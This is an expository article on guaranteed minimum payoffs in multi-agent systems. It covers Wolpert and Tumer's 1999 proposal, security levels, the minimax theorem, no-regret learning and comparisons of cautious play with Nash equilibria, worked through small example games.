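# Guaranteed minimum payoffs for agents, Pareto optimal Nash equilibria, and the welfare of the whole system

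## The 1999 proposal and the ideas it rests on

In game theory, a guaranteed minimum payoff is an amount that an agent can secure for itself whatever the other agents do. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it chooses among actions and tries to increase its own payoff. Such guarantees matter to the agent, and they may also interest whoever designs or runs the system it acts in, such as a road network, a market or a set of linked computers. The designer judges the outcome by a single measure for the whole system, and has to reach a good value of it through agents that do not care about it. If every agent is guaranteed a decent minimum payoff, that measure may also stay above a decent minimum.

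David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, researchers at NASA Ames Research Center, proposed a version of this idea in 1999. The proposal takes up about a paragraph of a long survey, and they did not work it out in detail.

*A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) deals with large collections of learning programs under little or no central control. Each program runs a reinforcement learning algorithm: it tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards. The paper uses the term *world utility*, written G, for the function by which the designer rates the possible histories of the whole system. An *agent's utility*, or payoff, is the quantity that the agent tries to increase. The design problem is to choose the agents' utilities so that agents who pursue them produce a high G, without relying on a detailed model of how the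 system behaves. A software designer can choose these utilities freely, whereas a designer who deals with people has to start from the preferences they already have and can at most add fines or rewards.

The task sometimes specifies the world utility, as when the operator of a data network wants the highest total throughput. In other cases the designer constructs it from the agents' utilities. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, give the sum of the utilities and the utility of the worst-off agent as examples, and note that optimizing each would lead to different behavior.

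### The helping game

A small game can introduce the other concepts the proposal needs. Two agents each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. The world utility is the sum of the two payoffs.

| First agent | Second agent | Payoffs | World utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | (2, 2) | 4 |
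| helps | does not help | (−1, 3) | 2 |
| does not help | helps | (3, −1) | 2 |
| does not help | does not help | (0, 0) | 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The helping game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma, has exactly one. Whatever the second agent does, the first gets 1 more by not helping. The same is true of the second, so neither helps and both get 0. Letting the agents randomize does not create another equilibrium, because any chance of helping lowers an agent's own expected payoff.

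One outcome *Pareto dominates* another if it is better for at least one agent and worse for none. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome dominates it, so that no agent can gain unless another loses. In the helping game, (2, 2) dominates (0, 0). The other three outcomes are all Pareto optimal, including the two lopsided ones, since moving from (3, −1) to (2, 2) would lower the first agent's payoff by 1. The game's only equilibrium, (0, 0), is therefore the only outcome that is Pareto dominated.

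### Weak triviality

A designer would presumably want the world utility to go up, or at least not down, when things improve for the agents all round. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this property *weakly trivial*. Take any two histories x and y that are consistent with the system's dynamics, and write gᵢ for the utility of agent i. The system is weakly trivial if, for every such pair,

gᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(y) for every agent i implies G(x) ≥ G(y).

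In other words, any change that leaves no agent worse off also leaves world utility no lower.

A sum of utilities always satisfies this. If G = Σ gᵢ, then G(x) − G(y) = Σ [gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)], which cannot be negative if none of its terms is. The utility of the worst-off agent satisfies it too, as does any other function of the agents' utilities that never falls when one of them rises. Some reasonable measures do not satisfy it. For example, a designer who dislikes inequality might use the sum of the payoffs minus their variance. A change from (0, 0) to (0, 6) harms nobody, yet it lowers this world utility from 0 to −3, because the sum is 6 and the variance is 9.

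Wolpert and Tumer observe that in a weakly trivial system the maxima of G are Pareto optimal. This is true when G is the sum of the agents' payoffs, because an outcome that dominated the maximum would have a larger sum. It is slightly too strong as a claim about all weakly trivial systems. If G is the payoff of the worst-off agent, then (1, 1) and (1, 5) have the same G although the second dominates the first, so a maximum of G could be dominated by another maximum. Still, with finitely many outcomes, at least one of those that tie for the highest G is Pareto optimal.

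The more serious limitation is that the definition covers few comparisons. In the helping game it covers only the one between (2, 2) and (0, 0). In every other pair of outcomes, one agent is better off and the other worse off, so weak triviality doesn't apply, but those are the pairs that matter when agents act separately. If both agents are helping and the first stops, it gains 1, the second loses 3, and the world utility drops from 4 to 2. If the second then stops too, it gains 1, the first loses 3, and the world utility drops to 0. Each agent gains from its own move, but the two moves together take the world utility from its highest value to its lowest.

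### Traffic and a crowded bar

Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with car traffic. Each driver wants to reach a destination quickly, and the world utility is the sum of the drivers' utilities, so the system is weakly trivial. But on a rush-hour freeway without carpool lanes or metering lights (signals that limit entry to the road), drivers pursuing their own goals cause congestion. Metering lights, or fines for misusing carpool lanes, would change the drivers' utilities and make traffic flow far better. Wolpert and Tumer conclude that weak triviality by itself "provides no assurances regarding world utility".

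*Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) shows how this can happen with a road example, which *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) uses again. Six drivers travel between two towns connected by two routes. Each route has one stretch that congests easily and one that hardly congests. When x drivers use a stretch, the cost to each of them is 10x if it congests easily and 50 + x if it hardly congests. The easily congested stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83.

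Now somebody builds a connecting road, with a cost of 10 + x, which lets a driver take both of the easily congested stretches and avoid the other two. The first driver to use it has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. The cost rises by 10 for each of the three drivers on the other route and falls by 1 for each of the two still on the first driver's old route, so the total cost rises from 498 to 524. One of the three drivers whose cost is now 93 can then reduce it by 1 by taking the connecting road too. That leaves two drivers on each of the three paths, all with a cost of 92, and none can gain by switching. All six would be better off if they ignored the new road, and by weak triviality the world utility would be no lower (here it would be higher). But that takes a joint change, which no driver can make alone.

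Learning programs can have the same problem. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each pick one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors has a total value of y·exp(−y/6), which is highest when six agents come. When visitors split each night's value equally, so that the world utility was the sum of the agents' rewards, the agents spread evenly over the week, about 24 to a night, and the average world reward in a typical run was 3.25. When each agent instead received the difference its presence made to the world reward, the average was 13.05. Six nights then had six visitors each, and the remaining 132 agents crowded into the seventh.

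The better arrangement could not last under equal splitting, because an agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing and would do better by joining one of the quiet nights. Yet if all 168 agents took turns at the quiet nights, each would average about 0.08 a week, compared with about 0.02 when they spread out evenly.

### Adding guarantees

Wolpert and Tumer were looking for "salient characteristics", features that one expects to find in systems with high world utility and that a designer can build in without modeling the system in detail. Their first candidate was weak triviality, but they rejected it because nothing in a weakly trivial system gives the agents an incentive to move together to a history that is better for all of them. The incentives apply to each agent individually and may lead it to hurt others.

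In the version of the survey dated April 1999, that is all they have to say in its favor or against it. A revised version from August of that year adds that weak triviality may still be useful if the agents have guarantees. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The system is weakly trivial.
2. Each agent has actions that come with a guarantee. If it takes one of them, its utility will be above a certain level regardless of what the other agents do.
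3. The agents are risk-averse, and each of them chooses an action with such a guarantee.
4. Each agent has a relatively large set of guaranteed values to choose from.
5. Weak triviality then gives "some assurances that world utility is not too low".

The third step drops the assumption that caused the trouble on the freeway, where drivers greedily choose whatever gives them the best payoff given what the others are doing. It assumes instead that agents are cautious and settle for an action with a known worst case. This is a substantial assumption, because a reinforcement learner that tries to maximize its average reward need not be cautious in this sense. The designer would have to build the caution in or have some reason to expect it.

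Wolpert and Tumer do not explain why the set of guaranteed values should be large. Presumably they think an agent with more guarantees to choose from is more likely to find a high one. The helping game offers little choice. An agent that does not help is guaranteed at least 0, while one that helps is guaranteed only −1, so two cautious agents will both decline to help. Their payoffs are certain to add up to at least 0, but a total of 4 was possible. Wolpert and Tumer do not specify what total is "too low", so the designer must decide whether 0 is.

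The 1999 proposal has two practical conditions. Enforcing the guarantees must not take many resources, and providing each agent with a good selection of them must not require an overly centralized infrastructure. The second condition matters because the approach is meant for systems with little central control.

Wolpert and Tumer also consider an extreme case in which every agent is guaranteed, for each action open to it, exactly the utility that the action would bring. They claim that the Nash equilibria and the Pareto optimal outcomes are then identical. Since the system is weakly trivial, they infer that the outcome with the highest world utility is a Nash equilibrium. If so, self-interest would no longer be an obstacle to the best outcome for the system, although there might also be worse equilibria.

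They are much less optimistic about anything short of this extreme. World utility may then be far below the best achievable, they say, because a Pareto optimal outcome can have poor world utility even when the system is weakly trivial.

They also concede that agents do not often have guaranteed lower bounds on their utility. Their main example of an exception is a computational market, where programs trade resources and can refuse any trade that would leave them worse off. In the revised survey, they still call weak triviality "a poor choice" as a general aim for designers. Wolpert and Tumer repeat in their work on routing that greedy agents in a weakly trivial system can drive world utility to its minimum. They turn instead to *factored* systems, in which any change by a single agent that raises its own utility also raises world utility.

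## What one agent can guarantee itself

In a game with finitely many actions, every agent has a guaranteed lower bound on its payoff, so such bounds are less rare than Wolpert and Tumer suggest. An agent can find the worst payoff that each of its actions might bring and choose the action whose worst payoff is highest. Randomizing between actions may raise the guarantee further. The height of this guarantee and what an agent must know to obtain it are what matter for the 1999 proposal.

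A *mixed strategy* is a list of the probabilities with which an agent picks each of its actions. The *security level* of agent i is

vᵢ = max over sᵢ of min over a₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where sᵢ is a mixed strategy of agent i, a₋ᵢ is a combination of actions by all the other agents, and uᵢ is agent i's expected payoff. A *maximin strategy* is one that reaches this maximum. The formula needs only the fixed actions of the others. If they randomize, agent i's expected payoff is a weighted average of what it would get against their fixed actions, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term.

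In the helping game, randomizing does not raise the guarantee. An agent that helps with probability p has an expected payoff of −p in the worst case. This is highest at p = 0, so the agent's security level is 0 and its maximin strategy is never to help.

The formula uses only the agent's own payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that an agent needs more than this to work out a Nash equilibrium, which also depends on the other agents' payoffs. Each agent can find its own guarantee, which fits Wolpert and Tumer's condition that guarantees should not require a centralized infrastructure.

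### Harsanyi's game

The economist John Harsanyi discussed the following two-agent game in 1964. The first number in each pair is the row agent's payoff.

| | Column agent: first action | Column agent: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent: first action | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Row agent: second action | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |

The row agent's first action guarantees it 0 and its second guarantees it 1, but it can guarantee itself more by mixing the two. If it plays its first action with probability p, it expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p when the column agent plays its first action, and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p when the column agent plays its second. The first payoff rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/4. This gives the row agent a security level of 1.5.

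The same calculation works for the column agent. If it plays its first action with probability q, its expected payoff is 2 − q against the row agent's first action and 4q against the second. These are equal at q = 2/5, which gives a security level of 1.6.

Both figures are expected payoffs. If the column agent plays its second action, the row agent's maximin strategy yields 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. A row agent that must never receive 0 has to play its second action every time, which guarantees it only 1. The higher guarantee also requires that the column agent not see the row agent's action before choosing its own. A hostile column agent that did see it could hold the maximin strategy to an average of 0.75.

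The game has no equilibrium in fixed actions, because in each of the four outcomes one agent would rather switch. In its only equilibrium, each agent randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its two actions. The column agent plays each action half the time, which gives the row agent an expected payoff of 1.5 from either action. The row agent plays its first action with probability 4/5, which gives the column agent 1.6 from either action. These equilibrium payoffs equal the agents' security levels.

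The strategies differ, however. If the row agent plays its equilibrium strategy and the column agent plays its second action, the row agent gets only 0.4, but with the maximin strategy it would still expect 1.5. Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable" and defended the maximin strategy as the rational choice in them. The game theorist Robert Aumann also saw little reason to play the equilibrium strategies in such a case.

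But neither pair of strategies is good for the two agents together. Suppose the row agent plays each of its actions half the time and the column agent always plays its first. The row agent then expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the column agent (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Both expect more than in the equilibrium, which is therefore Pareto dominated even though each agent can guarantee its equilibrium payoff. Without commitment, this better arrangement would not last, because the row agent could raise its payoff to 3 by always playing its first action. That would leave the column agent with 1, below its security level.

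### The minimax theorem

With more than two actions the same calculation becomes a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Write pᵢⱼ for the row agent's payoff when it plays action i and the column agent plays action j, and xᵢ for the probability that the row agent gives to action i. The program is to

maximize v subject to Σᵢ xᵢpᵢⱼ ≥ v for every j, with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

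For each action of the column agent, one constraint requires the row agent's expected payoff against that action to be at least v. In Harsanyi's game the constraints are 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ v and 2x₂ ≥ v. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding mixed Nash equilibria, even with two agents.

Now suppose that the column agent only wants to keep the row agent's payoff down. It picks probabilities yⱼ to

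minimize w subject to Σⱼ pᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ w for every i, with Σⱼ yⱼ = 1 and every yⱼ ≥ 0.

The lecture notes *Non-cooperative games* contain a short proof that this second program is the dual of the first, the program that one obtains by attaching a price to each constraint. A standard result on linear programs, strong duality, then implies that the two have the same optimal value. This gives the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928:

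max over x of min over y of p(x, y) = min over y of max over x of p(x, y),

where p(x, y) is the row agent's expected payoff. In a two-agent game, the most that an agent can guarantee itself is also the least to which the other can hold it. So an agent that has to reveal its probabilities first loses nothing by it, even against an opponent who wants to do it as much harm as possible.

The column agent in Harsanyi's game holds the row agent to 1.5 by playing each action half the time, as it does in the equilibrium. In both cases its probabilities must make the row agent indifferent between its actions, and only one mixture does that, so the equilibrium payoffs equal the security levels.

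In most games the other agents don't want to hurt anyone, so an agent that plays safe may get more than its security level. In the helping game, an agent that never helps gets 3 if the other one helps.

### Every equilibrium pays at least the security level

An agent does not have to be cautious for its security level to matter. Let s be a Nash equilibrium and let mᵢ be a maximin strategy of agent i. Then

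uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(mᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ.

The first inequality holds because agent i cannot gain if it alone deviates from the equilibrium, including by switching to mᵢ. The second holds because mᵢ gives agent i at least vᵢ whatever the others do. The argument works for any number of agents and for every equilibrium of the game. An agent's security level is therefore a lower bound on its utility whether the agents play an equilibrium or play cautiously.

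The proof requires all the agents to play the same equilibrium. Suppose two agents vote on which of them will lead. If they agree on the first agent, the payoffs are (2, 1); if they agree on the second, the payoffs are (1, 2); if they disagree, both get 0. Each agent's security level is 2/3, and both kinds of agreement are equilibria. But if each agent votes for itself, they are playing parts of different equilibria, and both get 0. Hargreaves Heap and Seven count it as an advantage of maximin strategies that they keep their guarantee however the agents combine them.

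### Reaching the security level by learning

Wolpert and Tumer had in mind learning programs that do not know the game they are in. Such a learner has no table of payoffs, so it cannot set up the linear program. It can still reach its security level on average if it keeps its *regret* low.

An agent's regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the total the agent actually received. A fixed action's total is what the agent would have received by playing it in every round while the others did exactly what they did. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) uses the standard definition of a *no-regret learner*, one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

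Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, constructed such a learner for an agent that knows only how many actions it has and the range of its payoffs, and that sees only its own payoff after each round. Their algorithm, Exp3, keeps a weight for each action. It usually picks actions in proportion to their weights, but occasionally picks among all of them with equal probability so that it keeps testing each one. It then divides the payoff by the probability of having picked that action, and raises the action's weight according to the result. The division corrects for trying some actions less often than others, so the payoff estimates are correct on average.

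The link to the security level takes two steps. First, the total of the best fixed action is at least what a maximin strategy would have earned on average against the same moves by the others, since that is a weighted average of the totals of the fixed actions. Second, a maximin strategy earns at least vᵢ per round against any moves. The learner's average payoff is therefore at least

vᵢ − (regret after T rounds)/T,

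and the second term shrinks to zero.

For payoffs between 0 and 1 and K actions, Auer and colleagues bound the expected regret over T rounds by 8√(e − 1)·√(TK ln K) + 8(e − 1)K + 2K ln K. The bound does not depend on how many actions the other agents have, which is useful in a large system. Convergence may be slow, though. For the row agent in Harsanyi's game, whose payoffs run from 0 to 3 and whose security level is 1.5, the bound guarantees an average of about 1.12 after ten thousand rounds and about 1.46 after a million. These are worst-case figures, and a learner may do better in practice.

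This weakens the 1999 proposal's assumption that agents are risk-averse and deliberately choose actions with a guarantee. A no-regret learner only tries to do well on average, and it gets the guarantee as a by-product. Not every reinforcement learner has this property, so the designer would have to choose an algorithm that does. The guarantee may also be worth little. In the helping game, each round in which an agent helps adds 1 to its regret compared with never helping. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner helps must therefore shrink towards 0, and two such learners end up with average payoffs close to 0.

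Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-Line Prediction and Boosting* derives a simple proof of the minimax theorem from the analysis of a learning algorithm. In one argument of this kind, two no-regret learners play each other repeatedly, one trying to raise a payoff and the other trying to lower it. Because the first has low regret, the average payoff is almost as high as its best reply to the second's average play would earn, so the average cannot be much below the min-max value. Likewise, because the second has low regret, the average cannot be much above the max-min value. The regrets vanish over time, and the max-min value can never exceed the min-max value, so the two values must be equal.

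### Three or more agents

With more than two agents, the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself (its security value) may be less than the lowest payoff the others can hold it to (its threat value). *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) uses these terms and analyzes a type of game in which the security value is 1/2 and the threat value is 3/4.

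In a simple version, three agents each choose left or right. The first agent gets 0 if both of the others match its choice and 1 otherwise. If it tosses a coin, it gets at least 1/2 on average, and it cannot guarantee more. If the other two randomize independently, the best they can do is limit it to 3/4 by each tossing a coin, since both then match it with probability 1/4. If they could share one coin, they would always choose the same side, and the first agent would get only 1/2. The gap arises because agents who randomize independently sometimes choose different sides.

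Anyone relying on a guarantee should use the lower number, because it holds even if the other agents coordinate. An agent with low regret is also assured of only the lower number, since the other agents' moves may be correlated over the rounds.

Hansen and colleagues note that the security value is easy to compute for any number of agents. The linear program stays the same, except that each combination of the others' actions now counts as one action of a single opponent. The computation is easy relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table grows quickly, since nine other agents with ten actions each already have a billion combinations.

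Symmetry may make an agent's security level easier to calculate. In the simulated bar with 168 agents and seven nights, the 167 other agents have 7¹⁶⁷ combinations of choices, but the nights are interchangeable. Picking a night at random is therefore a maximin strategy when visitors split each night's value equally. The other agents do the most harm by spreading out evenly, because crowding some nights would leave other nights quiet. The agent's security level is about 0.016 a week, slightly less than the 0.018 it gets in the equilibrium with 24 visitors a night.

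The threat value is much harder to compute. If the second agent plays action j with probability yⱼ and the third plays action k with probability zₖ, the pair occurs with probability yⱼzₖ. The constraints then contain products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. In one small game from Hansen and colleagues, every payoff is 0 or 1, but the threat value is the irrational number (3 − √5)/2, about 0.38. The security value in that game is 1/3.

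Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, proved that even approximating the threat value closely is NP-hard with three agents, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof starts from the problem of coloring the nodes of a network with three colors so that no two linked nodes have the same color. It turns any network with n nodes (n at least 4) into a game:

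1. The first and second agents each name a node and a color for it.
2. The third agent picks one of the other two and guesses which node that agent named.
3. The third agent gets 1 if its guess is right. It also gets 1 if the other two have given the same node different colors, or two linked nodes the same color. Otherwise it gets 0.

If a valid coloring exists, the first two agents can agree on it in advance and each name a random node with its proper color. They never contradict each other, and the third agent can only guess, so it gets 1/n. If no valid coloring exists, the first two agents' independent choices will sometimes contradict each other, and the third agent can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the threat value accurately enough to tell these cases apart would therefore show whether the network has a valid coloring.

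The third agent's security level is 1/n in both cases. It can guarantee that much by guessing at random, and the other two could keep it from getting more on any network if they used a shared random draw to always name the same node and color as each other. Only the effect of the two mixing independently is hard to work out.

The literature often blurs the distinction between the threat value and the security level. Borgs and colleagues introduce the threat value as a payoff that any player can guarantee itself, and *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) describes it similarly. With three or more agents, an agent can be sure of getting its threat value only if it knows the probabilities of the others' actions before it chooses. The threat value matters mainly for punishment in repeated games, where *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) still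 cites the hardness of computing it as an obstacle. The 1999 proposal needs only the security level.

### How safe strategies compare with equilibria

An agent that plays safe might get a much lower payoff than it would in an equilibrium. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) looked for settings in which this loss is small or zero. He takes the position of someone who programs a single agent and does not want to rely on the others being rational, or even on their working properly.

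In one of his examples, two agents each send a message over one of two lines. Suppose the fast line is worth 9 to a lone user and the slow line 7.2, and each value halves if both agents use that line. An agent that picks the fast line with probability 4/9 has an expected payoff of 6 whatever the other does. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each agent picks the fast line with probability 2/3 and also has an expected payoff of 6.

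Tennenholtz proved a general result for games with two agents and two actions each. It applies when neither agent has a dominated action (one that is never better than the other action and sometimes worse) and an agent's two actions never bring it the same payoff against the same move by the other. In these games, if an agent's maximin strategy is mixed, it guarantees the agent the payoff it would get in a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as in Harsanyi's game.

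The result may fail if the maximin strategy is a fixed action. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, the row agent's payoffs against the column agent's first and second actions are 100 and 40 if it plays its own first action, and 60 and 50 if it plays its second. It can guarantee itself 50 by always playing its second action, but the game's only equilibrium gives it an expected payoff of 52. In that equilibrium, the column agent pursues its own payoff and plays its first action a fifth of the time. If the column agent never played that action, the row agent could get no more than 50.

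He also covers two-agent games with more actions in which payoffs depend on which actions the agents choose but not on who chooses which, as in some votes. If such a game has an equilibrium in which both agents use all their actions, an agent can guarantee its payoff in that equilibrium by copying the other agent's probabilities. When the other agent plays those probabilities, the agent gets the same payoff from each of its own actions. Swapping the two agents' actions doesn't change the payoffs, so if the agent plays those probabilities itself, it gets that same payoff against each of the other's actions.

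The equilibrium that a safe strategy matches may be poor. The message game has two more equilibria, in which the agents use different lines and get 9 and 7.2. In either of these, both agents get more than the 6 they can guarantee themselves.

For larger systems, Tennenholtz accepts a strategy that guarantees only a fraction of the equilibrium payoff. A strategy is *C-competitive* if, as the number of agents grows, it guarantees the agent at least about 1/C of its payoff in its worst equilibrium.

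In a game with two lines, each of n agents picks a line and shares its value equally with the line's other users. The fast line is worth X and the slow one αX, with α between 1/2 and 1. In equilibrium, each agent gets about X(1 + α)/n, whichever line it picks. An agent can instead pick the fast line with probability α/(1 + α). Its expected payoff is then lowest when the others split evenly between the lines, at about 4αX/((1 + α)n). The ratio of the equilibrium payoff to this minimum is (1 + α)²/(4α), which is highest at α = 1/2, where it is 9/8. The agent can therefore guarantee itself at least about 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff.

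If the slow line can be arbitrarily slow, the ratio is at most 4/3, provided that the agent always uses the fast line when α is below 1/3. With more than two lines, Tennenholtz's bound is the average speed of the lines divided by the speed of the slowest. The bound is close to 1 if the lines have similar speeds, but very weak if one is much slower than the rest.

His last example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest of n bidders wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder's valuation, the most it would pay, is drawn at random between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with valuation v bids (1 − 1/n)v. Even if the others bid up to their full valuations, this bid wins whenever all their valuations are below it. This guarantees the bidder at least a fraction (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of its expected equilibrium payoff, which is 1/2 with two bidders and falls towards 1/e, about 37%, as the number of bidders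 grows. Unlike a true security level, this guarantee depends on the distribution of valuations and on nobody bidding more than the good is worth to them. If the others could bid any amount, they could always outbid the bidder, and it could not guarantee itself a positive payoff.

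## What happens when agents choose guaranteed payoffs

The 1999 proposal assumes that risk-averse agents choose actions that guarantee a minimum payoff. This seems most plausible when agents lose nothing by being cautious, as in Harsanyi's game, where the equilibrium gives each agent only its security level, the most it can guarantee itself. Hargreaves Heap and Seven recount that Aumann and Michael Maschler leaned towards caution in 1972. In 1985, Aumann saw little reason for agents to play the equilibrium in games like Harsanyi's.

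Maximin strategies need not be best replies to each other. If the row agent in Harsanyi's game plays its maximin strategy, the column agent expects 3.25 from its first action, about twice the 1.6 it can guarantee itself. A column agent that expects the row agent to play maximin therefore has good reason to switch to that action. The row agent would still get 1.5, which its maximin strategy brings whatever the column agent does. But a row agent that anticipates the switch would do better by always playing its own first action, which would bring it 3 and leave the column agent with 1.

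*An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* (Morgan and Sefton, 2002) tested how people play two games of this type, each with three actions per player. The equilibrium strategy was riskier in one game than in the other. Neither the equilibrium strategy nor the maximin strategy accounted for more than 53% of the choices in either game, and players did not settle on one of the two as the experiment went on. How well each strategy described behavior also depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was. A designer who needs cautious agents thus cannot count on people to play safe, even where playing safe guarantees them their equilibrium payoff.

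### Cautious agents may do better than equilibrium players

Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare what agents actually receive rather than what they can guarantee themselves. They ask whether people who see the world as zero-sum, and so always play maximin, harm themselves when it is not. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued long ago that competition should weed out anyone who fails to maximize, which suggests that these people do harm themselves.

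The main counterexample is a symmetric game with three actions, here labeled A, B and C. The table gives an agent's own payoff.

| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each agent plays A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, and expects 5.75. The maximin strategy is to play B with probability 5/8 and C with probability 3/8. It yields 5.5 on average if the other agent plays A or C, and 6.5 if the other plays B. The security level is therefore 5.5, slightly below the equilibrium payoff. But a cautious agent plays B more often than not, so two cautious agents each expect

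(5/8)(6.5) + (3/8)(5.5) = 6.125.

Both agents do better than in the equilibrium. If the world utility is the sum of the payoffs, cautious play guarantees a total of 11 and actually produces 12.25, while the equilibrium produces 11.5. The best possible total is 16, when both agents play B.

When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player expects 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that in a population with only these two types, maximin players could spread among equilibrium players, but equilibrium players could not spread among maximin players. This conclusion depends on excluding all other types. An agent that always plays B could spread among maximin players, because it would expect 7.625 against them, more than they get from each other.

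A second example shows what happens when an opponent plays the best reply to a maximin player. The game again has three actions, but the payoffs are only ranks from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the agents do not randomize. Both agents get 5 in the only equilibrium and 6 if both play maximin. If one agent switches to the best reply to maximin, its payoff rises from 6 to 7, and the maximin player's rises even more, from 6 to 8.

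### Turning an equilibrium payoff into a guarantee

A designer who can adjust the agents' utilities may be able to raise their guarantees without changing their incentives. Two games are *strategically equivalent* if they have the same agents and actions and each agent's payoffs differ only by an amount that depends on the other agents' actions:

ũᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + hᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

Agent i cannot influence hᵢ, so the extra term cancels when the agent compares its own actions. The best responses and Nash equilibria therefore stay the same. The security levels and maximin strategies may change, because they depend on how bad the other agents' actions are for agent i.

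Hargreaves Heap and Seven use this freedom to prove that any equilibrium payoffs can become guaranteed payoffs. For any equilibrium of a two-agent game, there is a strategically equivalent game in which that equilibrium pays the same as before and each agent's security level equals its payoff in it. The construction is short:

1. Write Uᵢ for agent i's payoff in the chosen equilibrium, and pick a fixed action bᵢ that is a best response to what the other agent does there.
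2. Set hᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = Uᵢ − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ). Action bᵢ now pays exactly Uᵢ whatever the other agent does.
3. In the equilibrium, bᵢ already had an expected payoff of Uᵢ, so the adjustments average zero there and the equilibrium payoff does not change.
4. No strategy can guarantee more than Uᵢ, since none earns more than that against the other agent's equilibrium strategy.

The result also holds for any number of agents, but it is less useful to the designer than it sounds. In the helping game, the equilibrium payoff is 0 and the best response is not to help, which yields 3 if the other agent helps and 0 otherwise. The construction therefore subtracts 3 from an agent's payoff whenever the other agent helps, which removes the entire benefit of receiving help. Each agent can still guarantee itself 0, but if both help, they now get −1 each instead of 2.

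In the game with actions A, B and C, the construction does raise the security level, from 5.5 to 5.75, but it leaves two cautious agents worse off. With B as the best response, it adds 1.75 to an agent's payoff when the other plays A, and subtracts 2.25 when the other plays B and 1.25 when the other plays C. B then always gives 5.75 and is the only maximin strategy. Two cautious agents therefore both play B and get exactly 5.75 each, when they used to get 6.125.

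The designer also needs to know the game well, because the adjustments depend on the agents' payoffs and on the equilibrium. Wolpert and Tumer looked for a method that works without such a detailed model.

Other adjustments make cautious agents strictly better off than equilibrium players. They select one action for each agent and add a bonus to the other agent's payoff whenever that action is taken. Each agent's selected action must be a best response to some action of the other agent that gives it no bonus. That other action is then the worst case, which makes the selected action a maximin strategy. Two cautious agents therefore always collect their bonuses, while two equilibrium players collect them only sometimes or never.

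Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that this is possible if both agents randomize in the equilibrium and at least one of them has three or more actions. The equilibrium payoff can stay the same, and the advantage of cautious play over it can be as large as the designer likes. If both agents randomize in every equilibrium of the game, the adjustments can make cautious play better than all the equilibria at once. But when equilibrium players sometimes collect the bonus, the designer has to deduct a constant to keep their average payoff unchanged, and this lowers the payoff that cautious play guarantees. The guarantee falls further as the advantage of cautious play grows.

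### How often caution pays

Equilibrium play may equally well be better than maximin play, and the guaranteed payoff is not enough to tell which is better. Hargreaves Heap and Seven adjust the game with actions A, B and C by subtracting 4 from an agent's payoff when the other agent plays A and adding 3 when it plays B or C. The maximin strategy is then to play C, which guarantees 4. Two cautious agents get 6 each, and two equilibrium players get 5.25 each. A further adjustment adds 1 when the other agent plays B and subtracts 1 when it plays C. The guarantee, the equilibrium payoff and every best response stay the same, but two cautious agents get only 5 each.

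In some games, cautious play is strictly better for both agents than every equilibrium. In others, some equilibrium is strictly better for both than cautious play. Almost all games of either kind stay that way if all payoffs change slightly, and the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all payoffs. The first kind requires at least two actions for each agent and at least three for one of them, while two actions each are enough for the second kind to occur.

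Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which each agent has three actions and ranks the nine outcomes without ties, considering only fixed actions. A third of the games have exactly one equilibrium. In these, maximin play and equilibrium play coincide 73% of the time, equilibrium play is better for both agents 23% of the time, and maximin play is better for both 4% of the time. Neither rule is better in every game, as they conclude, but where the two differ, equilibrium play is better about six times as often. The games people actually face may be distributed differently.

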